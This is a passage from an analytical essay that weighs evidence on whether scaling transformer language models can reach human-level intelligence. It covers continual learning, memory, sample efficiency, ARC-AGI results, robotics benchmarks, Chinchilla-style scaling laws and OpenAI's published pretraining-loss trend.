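Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system with full marks for everything except retaining information between sessions could score 90, and he doubts that it would be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which suggests a different formula. If they multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root instead of adding them up, GPT-5 would score zero.

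Which formula is better depends on the job. Forgetting a proof by the next day matters little if a system is only needed to check it, but that kind of forgetting would make the system much less useful as a colleague. The ten separate scores are therefore more useful to a forecaster than the total.

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a companion article, says the largest remaining challenges are vision and continual learning. According to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*, the researchers thought that only continual learning needed a breakthrough and that ordinary research and engineering would be enough for the rest. One of them, Adam Khoja, gave a 50% chance that some model would score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. To score 95, a model with full marks for everything else would still need at least half marks for storing memories.

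Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes another standard, from Google DeepMind, which compares a system with people who are skilled at each task. A "competent" AGI does better than half of them over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" AGI does better than 90%. The 2025 version of the DeepMind paper placed AI below the competent level.

### Learning after training

Continual learning means improving through experience while keeping earlier knowledge. Researchers can test for it with a series of tasks in which the early ones teach something the later ones require.

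*Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains how brains learn new things while retaining old ones. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly. A language model has one set of weights for everything, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned earlier. Researchers first reported this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in small networks in 1989.

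In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved in the next few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Steven Byrnes agrees with Patel. People spend years building new ideas on earlier ones, and he doubts that a network with fixed weights can do the same by consulting notes.

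*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a definition that covers both weights and notes. A learner has parameters θ and a store s outside them, which can contain memories, skills and plans. Experience e changes one or both:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here U is the learner's method of updating. An agent whose model stays fixed after training learns only by changing s.

The exam tests agents with fixed parameters on 120 sequences of professional tasks, each with five levels. In one sequence, a company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first finds out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips. It then measures the errors that one bug causes, adapts the fixes to the old design, and checks the result for security. Finally, it writes a notice for customers who bought earlier chips. Each level draws on the previous ones, and the agent passes a level only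 if it satisfies every item on a checklist.

The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in the company's Claude Code software, passed 286 of the 600 levels (47.7%) and completed 28 of the 120 sequences (23.3%). The first figure understates how often it passed the levels it attempted, because failing a level ends the sequence and all its remaining levels count as failures. The system attempted the first level of every sequence and another level after each of the 258 passes that did not complete a sequence, for a total of 378 attempts. It therefore passed about 76% of the levels it attempted, with a second try allowed after feedback. An assistant with this pass rate is useful but would need close supervision.

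The exam score depends on professional skill as well as learning. An agent that already had the skill to verify processors could do well without learning anything from the first level, and one that learned quickly could still fail because it lacked that skill. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tries to separate the two by building six domains around hidden regularities that a model could not have learned in pretraining, so an agent's results improve only if it uses earlier experience.

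Other researchers change the weights. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three common ways to limit forgetting when doing so. One mixes old examples into the new training, another slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, and a third adds capacity for new skills. Google built Hope, a network whose parts update at different speeds. It modelled language better than a standard transformer, but Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that it doesn't solve forgetting. He adds that developers have a reason to keep weights fixed, which is to make sure that a working model keeps working.

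In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities had a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. A group at MIT had GPT-6 Astra change 0.016% of a smaller model's weights, which raised that model's score on another maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Neither result is continual learning yet. In the Illinois experiment, every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

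The evidence supports a limited version of the sceptics' claim. Models with fixed weights can learn on the job by taking notes, and by October 2026 they did this well enough to get through an average of about two and a half linked assignments before failing or finishing. Nobody has shown that notes can replace years of experience. Someone who has read a thorough handbook on a firm's accounts may still be slower and make more mistakes than someone who has kept those accounts for a year. If a network like Hope turns out to be necessary, the sceptics will have been right about transformers but not about machines in general.

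### Lasting memory

A system has lasting memory if it can recall and use what it learned earlier, after a delay and without a reminder. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest testing this by asking a model to recall an address from earlier in the day, summarise the ending of a draft novel it saw the day before, or format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed that week.

Developers mostly work around the models' lack of lasting memory. They give the model a long context, so that earlier conversations are part of its input, or they let it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. Long contexts are expensive, and they fill up. If an office worker reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day, or about 40,000 tokens, those words would fill a million-token context in 25 working days. A file of notes lasts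 longer, but the model has to select what to record before it is clear what will be needed.

These are good reasons to expect errors in long tasks. But people use notes too, and a search tool that reliably finds the right note gives the system the memory the task requires. Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger point about experience that is hard to write down, such as a sense of which clients are likely to pay late.

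Retrieving what a model learned in training is a separate ability, and GPT-5 did no better at it than GPT-4. Both models often made up an answer when they didn't know one. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Accuracy also rose by four points, so the newer model did not improve its rate simply by declining to answer. A careful person would still admit ignorance much more often than GPT-6 Astra does.

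### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A person who hears or reads 15,000 words a day takes in about 10^8 words by the age of eighteen, or about 10^9 at 150,000 words a day. A large model may train on 3 × 10^13 tokens, or about 2.25 × 10^13 words, which is 22,500 to 225,000 times as many as the person takes in.

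Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* makes a similar comparison with driving, and raises the question of how teenagers learn 10,000 times faster than Waymo's self-driving cars.

The comparison of word counts leaves out what a child sees, and it leaves out evolution, which gave the child a brain suited to learning. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has already received as many bytes through the eyes as a large model reads in training. The figures therefore show that people need far less text than transformers do, but not that brains have a learning method 100,000 times better than the one used to train transformers.

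Where the data exist, a model's inefficient learning mainly adds to the cost of training. Developers train a model once and then run many copies of it, so they can spread that cost across its users. If training costs a billion dollars and 100 million people use the model, each person's share is ten dollars. A student can't spread the cost of a medical education this way.

Poor sample efficiency could limit what a model can do where large amounts of data don't exist. A new company has only one history, and a month-old field of science has only a few papers. In such cases it matters how quickly the model learns after training, which can differ from how quickly it learned during training. Researchers showed in 2020 that a language model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In August 2026, Generalist and Skild each showed a robot model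 that could complete a task after a single human demonstration, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. A model that learns slowly in training can therefore learn quickly in use, perhaps because the long training teaches it what new tasks tend to have in common.

The amount of training a model needs is a harder problem in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens before receiving a single score. A pass-or-fail score gives an average of one bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise. If the model passes one time in a hundred, the average is 0.08 bits.

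The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that a model needed about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to improve as much as it did from doing 100 times as much computation while answering. He also estimated that developers had by then increased reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which nobody could pay.

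Ord's estimate is a good reason not to assume that more of the same training will continue the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025. It doesn't set a limit on reinforcement learning, because it holds the method fixed. Developers can find ways to get more information from each attempt, for example by scoring each step separately. They can also start from a better pretrained model, which succeeds more often and so provides more information per result.

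### Unfamiliar problems

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has long argued that AI systems lack the human ability to form an abstract idea and apply it in a new situation. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure a similar ability. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule, such as "recolour the largest shape", turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little.

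People find the puzzles fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and together solved all of them. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training. Language models were still well behind people in January 2025, when ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, wrote that new ideas were still needed.

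ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. In the table below, the first row comes from ARC Prize's review of 2025, the scores from the launch of ARC-AGI-3 come from ARC Prize (2026), and the rest come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
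|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Best at launch | – | 0.26% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 in November, so the result doesn't depend on one company's methods.

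ARC-AGI-3 also counts how many actions a player needs, which makes it a test of sample efficiency. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and on average it used 51.7% fewer. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. It now finds that once a leading model has learned how a game works, the model usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

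Astra did this by writing a compact description of each game. In one note it recorded the level, the rotation of a part and the lengths of several mechanisms, and in another it listed, in order, which parts to extend or shorten. Claude Opus 5 had done a simpler version of this in July. The Decoder reports that the model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

Astra's score depended heavily on memory. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored 62.7%. In a second set-up, OpenAI's own software kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed it when it grew too long. With the same weights, Astra then scored 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% even with extended reasoning switched off. The network seems to have been able to do the task but to have scored lower in the standard set-up because it lost its earlier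 reasoning.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers discount the higher score because it relied on company software that rival developers can't use. That is a sensible objection to ranking companies by the score, but a weaker one to comparing Astra with people, because a person playing a game also remembers the last few minutes and doesn't depend on notes alone. The comparison would be unfair if Astra could run code and the people couldn't. ARC Prize tested Astra with code separately. Astra wrote its own maze solver, combat solver and model of moving guards, but ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

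The best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. At electricity prices, the energy a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Sceptics can draw a better argument from the table. In early July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 8% on ARC-AGI-3. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. People do well on both tests, so the high scores on the first did not show that these models could handle unfamiliar problems in general. A benchmark measures a broad ability only if success on it carries over to other tasks, and here it carried over poorly. Models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 could likewise do poorly on the next test. ARC Prize says it isn't calling Astra AGI, because the test's games have fixed rules and clear endings, which much of life lacks.

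But the gap closed within six months of ARC-AGI-3's launch, which is hard to reconcile with the view that transformers lack the ability altogether.

### Cause and physical events

LeCun thinks that language models lack the ability to use a model of cause and effect to predict what will happen after an action that nobody has tried. His proposed world models are meant to supply this ability. Someone who has only seen people carry umbrellas on wet days can predict rain from umbrellas, but someone who understands the cause also knows that handing out umbrellas won't make it rain. People apply this kind of understanding to objects without effort. For example, a child knows that a ball rolling behind a sofa should come out on the other side.

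ARC-AGI-3 gives some evidence against him, because a player has to work out what each action causes. But its games move in turns and follow exact rules, unlike real objects that slide, bend and bounce, so the games suit a model that writes their rules down as algebra.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and their colleagues, tested models on continuous motion using a new game like pinball, in which the player uses flippers to keep a ball in the air. Small, careful bounces work much better than hitting the ball as hard as possible. No model had seen the game in training. On the first try, newer Claude models did about as well as older ones (Claude Mythos Preview was an exception in one of the study's other tasks), but the newer models improved much more on later tries. So the progress between generations came mostly from learning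 from the results, and less from a better initial sense of how the ball would move.

The same researchers had models steer a four-legged robot through eleven simulated tasks, with a separate trained controller moving its legs. The best model, Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. In one task, invisible walls block the direct way to a visible goal, and the robot has to work out where they are from its failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% on this task, and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 3%. Models also had trouble keeping track of where they were and remembering the layout of a space.

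These failures are good evidence for LeCun's view, at least about models from the first half of 2026. But they might come as much from poor vision as from a poor grasp of causes. The companion analysis to Hendrycks and colleagues' work raised the same possibility for GPT-5, which reasoned nearly as well as people about problems in text but did badly at finding rules in pictures.

In a small experiment, a robot was asked to put a block in a bowl covered with a sheet of paper. Generalist's robot model removed the paper first, although nobody had told it to. Opus 5, a general language model that controlled a robot arm directly, also put the block in the covered bowl, but it took seven minutes, compared with about seven seconds for the specialised model.

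LeCun continues to work on the alternative. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model that he developed with three colleagues. The model adjusts while it plans if, for example, an object turns out to be lighter than expected. If systems of this kind far outperform language models at physical tasks, that will support his preference for a different design. It won't show that transformers can't learn physics, because developers can also train transformers to predict the results of actions.

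### Bodily and tacit skill

Much tacit knowledge is bodily, such as judging how hard to hold an egg. The computer scientist Peter Denning argued in 2023 that much human know-how never gets into text, and that a model trained on text therefore can't acquire it. Robots offer a direct test of such skills, since observers can see whether a robot picks up the egg.

In July 2026 the results supported Denning. Berman and colleagues asked language models to move a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, for example to put a plate on a stove. The models received pictures and gripper sensor readings, and gave a command for each movement. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. No model ever got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. Part of the problem was that balancing a robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every few seconds, so the researchers had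 to pause the simulation for each command.

A specialised model scored 86% on the same kitchen tasks. Such models are often language models with further training. Google made one of the first by training a language model that could process images to turn a picture and an instruction into a position for the gripper, using 130,000 robot demonstrations. So text alone may leave out manual skill, as Denning says, but a transformer can learn much of it from other data.

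Two months later GPT-6 Astra did much better without specialised robot training. In tests by Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robot models, Astra succeeded in placing a block in a bowl 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It also briefly ranked first on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models. Robotics researchers disagree about what this means. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that a single large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra is too slow and reacts too poorly to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on board a robot.

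The broadest test so far is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), which gave nine language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each of ten tasks, a model practised five times and kept only the notes and programs it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

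GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the nine, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded in all 40 episodes of four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart, and walking to a goal without disturbing the packages in its way. On the other six tasks, which included moving a chess piece, pouring water and loading a dishwasher, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes.

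Grasping was a major difficulty. In 90 attempts, the nine models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a model succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In another test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after the researchers warned them it was fragile. An ordinary adult could do nearly all of this without practice, so the models are still far below human level in manual skill.

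Some of the remaining difficulty comes from the link between model and robot. In a separate experiment, Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took about 17 minutes. Robocurve then let the same model vary its speed and send several commands at once. It succeeded in all 10 attempts, took about four minutes, and cost $13 an attempt instead of $164.

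It is therefore too early to say that language models can't acquire bodily skill. Astra's gains with the block came from a new general model, and its gains with the bottles came from better surrounding software. The specialised models achieved their kitchen results through training on demonstrations. None of these advances required giving up the transformer. But nobody has yet shown a general language model handling cloth or breakable dishes reliably, and training on more text seems unlikely to change that.

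How much this matters for human-level intelligence depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure mental ability, so a system could score 100% on their definition and still be unable to do the laundry. Someone who counts surgery or plumbing as part of human intelligence will set a higher standard, and a forecast about jobs has to include such work. Sceptics sometimes make the stronger claim that abstract thought depends on bodily skill. The 2026 results count against this, because the models that couldn't load a washing machine could solve unfamiliar puzzles in fewer moves than most people.

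## What scaling laws predict and how far they reach

Tests of particular abilities record what models can do today. A forecast about larger models needs a trend, and the most regular one in the field is the fall in prediction loss as models grow. People who expect scaling to reach human-level intelligence get there from this trend in three steps:

1. Loss falls predictably as parameters, data and computation increase.
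2. Lower loss brings new abilities.
3. Those abilities eventually add up to human level.

Each step needs its own evidence, and the evidence gets weaker down the list.

### The formula and the studies behind it

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many transformers, ranging from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, so with plenty of data, each tenfold increase in parameters cut it by about 16%. Whether a network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference. The researchers advised developers to spend extra computation mainly on bigger models, with 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text for ten times the computation.

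Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

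The 2022 study also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss a perfect model would still have. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, many words could reasonably follow "She ordered a". The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Here is the predicted loss for a model of Chinchilla's size, and for one with ten times the parameters and ten times the data.

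| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the larger model needs about 6 × 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many as the smaller model's 6 × 10^23. This halves the avoidable part of the loss. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token rises only from 14% to 16%, but the gain compounds with each token. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, the larger model gives the actual text a probability about 10^53 times as high.

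Another tenfold increase would take 140 trillion tokens, but LeCun estimates that nearly all the public text on the internet amounts to 20 to 30 trillion. If D stays at 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.76 even for an infinitely large model. A lower loss would require other data, or methods that get more out of the same data.

The constants were also less certain than they looked. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, recovered the data from a graph in the DeepMind paper and fitted the formula again. They pointed out that margins of error as narrow as the original ones would require more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Their own estimate of E is 1.82, and with their constants the same hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89. The correction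 therefore moved the estimated floor by about as much as the original formula predicted the hundredfold increase would lower the loss. The new fit has the same general shape, but the constants are too uncertain to give a precise limit.

The best evidence for the first step is a prediction made in advance. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how its researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Companies will commit large sums to a single training run because they can make such predictions.

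### From lower loss to new abilities

The formula has no term for what a model can do. Supporters of scaling still expect abilities to follow, because arithmetic, deduction and knowledge of people all help to predict text. They can also point to past models, whose history OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. On the test set that OpenAI now uses, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of a chain of thought. Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the loss fell below 0.8.

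Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. For anyone who wants to forecast a particular ability, this uncertainty is a large gap in the argument, and simple arithmetic helps explain it.

Loss is an average over all tokens, so a rarely needed ability barely affects it. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on difficult mathematics, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer on those tokens from 1% to 99%. Its loss on them falls by about 4.6, but its average loss falls by less than 0.0005, which is too small to see on a graph of average loss. Loss is an even poorer guide to ability on tasks with many steps, because errors compound. If a model's accuracy on each of twenty steps rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 12% to 82%, so a gradual improvement can look like a sudden new ability.

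Some researchers relate abilities directly to computation instead of using the loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined about 5,000 existing evaluation results with 2,000 new ones. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the best models reach, using an S-shaped curve that rises and then levels off. Developers can use such a curve to estimate what to expect for their budget. It is less useful for judging whether models can reach human-level intelligence, because it has to level off at the benchmark's maximum score even if models keep improving at other tasks.

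In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected mainly that scaling laws describe loss, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, while users care about what the model can do, which no law governs. They added that if models can only do tasks represented in their training data, new abilities will stop appearing once the data covers nearly all the tasks it can, even if loss keeps falling.

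They are right that there is no law. Their reason for expecting trouble depends on the "if", which looked doubtful by late 2026, since no training set could have included the proof of an unproved theorem. A defender could answer that theorem proving in general is well represented in training data, even when a particular theorem is new. But most of the intellectual work people do is also well represented in that sense, so the objection would no longer imply much of a limit.

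Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, raised the related worry in *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023) that a model can predict text like its training text well without learning a rule that works elsewhere. For example, most multiplication problems that people write down use short numbers, so a model could keep lowering its loss by getting better at those and never find the general method. Training can produce a general rule, as it did for the small network that added numbers modulo 113, but it isn't guaranteed to. Skalse's point is a good reason to test models on problems unlike their training data, even when their loss is low.

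The third step has the least support, because no point on the loss curve corresponds to human-level intelligence. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) reported that people guess the next token less accurately than even quite small models, which could do hardly any of the things that people can. Predicting text as well as a person therefore doesn't require human-level intelligence, and a forecaster has to decide from other evidence how low the loss must go. It may also be that no loss is low enough, since a model could predict text about a physical task perfectly and still be unable to do the task.

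### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Outsiders had few figures for the loss of leading models until late 2026. In November, Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements for its models since GPT-3.5, on a set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. He calls the loss log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. At a loss of 0.76, perplexity is about 2.1, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. These figures can't be compared with the 1.94 in the worked example, because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

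Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It started to fall with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model has a lower loss still. According to OpenAI, its researchers had been giving their models open problems for more than a year when they switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and began to get groundbreaking mathematical results.

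In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

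Loss fell faster in 2026, but scaling laws predict that the fall should slow if computation grows steadily, because each further reduction takes more computation than the one before. The mismatch is less puzzling given that the graph plots loss against dates, while the formula relates it to parameters and data. Loss can stay flat for years because a company doesn't build larger base models, then fall quickly because it builds one or finds a better method. Pachocki attributes the 2026 fall mostly to long-term investments in research and computation, and only a smaller part to AI doing the research. Without N and D for each model, nobody outside the company can check whether the formula held.

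Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but accepts that it is possible, since the test set is small. He is also unsure whether the figures correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old method and 950 under the new one, and two models predict the whole file equally well. If the model using the old method has a loss of 0.91 per token, the model using the new one has a loss of 0.96, because the same total is spread over fewer tokens. An uncorrected change could have hidden some real progress in 2024 and made the flat stretch look flatter.

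It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, though. A company's models might also do better on its own code for uninteresting reasons, such as having trained on similar code. Microsoft's results are a partial check on that. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the same test set with the same tokens and got a loss of 0.819, which its AI chief Mustafa Suleyman describes as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If a second company can reach a similar loss, OpenAI's familiarity with its own code is unlikely to fully explain its result. Ord's doubt is still a reason not to rely heavily on the exact factor of seven.

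The link between loss and mathematical ability is harder to judge. Mowshowitz points out that the two improving at about the same time doesn't show that one caused the other, because everything about these models keeps improving. Pachocki expects further major abilities, though he doesn't know which, when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, which at the recent rate would be roughly half a year after 0.76. He also expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as loss approaches its unknown floor. Both predictions may be correct, but they are so flexible that they are hard to refute. An impressive new ability at 0.69 would support him only a little, since one appears most years.

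### The progress that loss misses

Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves what a model can do but doesn't lower its pretraining loss. Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, makes it a main objection to using loss alone as a limit on development. He published Anthropic's loss curve and compared loss with a single score that combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for OpenAI's models.

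| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores span 22 points. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also hardly differ in loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

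Between 2023 and late 2025, most of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and from the move to models that reason at length. On Epoch AI's public capabilities index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December, while loss barely changed. Loss then began to fall, and by late April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7. That is a gain of 6.6 points in about four and a half months, compared with 5.1 in the previous four, so capabilities improved only slightly faster, if at all. METR's researchers have tried to explain why loss broke its trend and broad capability measures didn't. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

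Sceptics can cite these years as support, because anyone who forecast progress from pretraining loss alone would have predicted near stagnation and missed the development of reasoning models.

How far scaling laws reach depends on what reinforcement learning adds. Pachocki distinguishes pretraining, which creates a model's latent abilities, from later "elicitation", in which prompting and further training bring them out. On this view, reinforcement learning could turn GPT-4's successors into reasoning models because GPT-4 could already use a chain of thought to some effect, and the same training would have done far less for GPT-2. That seems plausible but is difficult to test, because one can say that any ability that appears after training was already latent. A stricter version would predict how much a given amount of reinforcement learning improves base models with different losses.

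Post-training may also improve models less evenly than pretraining does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on WeirdML, which gives models unusual machine-learning tasks, five attempts to submit working code, and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, the gains were mainly in areas that developers targeted, unlike those from pretraining, in which one general objective improved many abilities that nobody had targeted.

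None of this supports the stronger claim that transformers can't reach human-level intelligence, since the reasoning models were transformers too. The years of flat loss are also not evidence that larger base models had stopped improving. GPT-4.5 was larger than its predecessors and had lower loss, as the formula predicts. It scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, without o3's training in reasoning.

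### Whether better algorithms help the case for scaling

Loss can also fall because developers use computation more efficiently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers measure this by how much less computation a new method needs to reach the same capability. A method that needs a third of the computation is a threefold gain in efficiency, and it shifts the whole curve relating computation to capability by that factor. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the rate, which imply that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three to four times a year. At three times a year, better methods alone would match the hundredfold increase in the worked example in a little over four years.

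Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, though he still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish, who co-led the 2020 study, says that outsiders have generally overestimated how much computation these models took. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* also reports that he thinks progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

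Sceptics can fairly say that people repeatedly had to invent new methods, which at first seems to be a problem for those who believe in scaling. If more computation were all that mattered, the leading models should be the ones that used much more of it, and spending alone should be enough to predict when future abilities will arrive.

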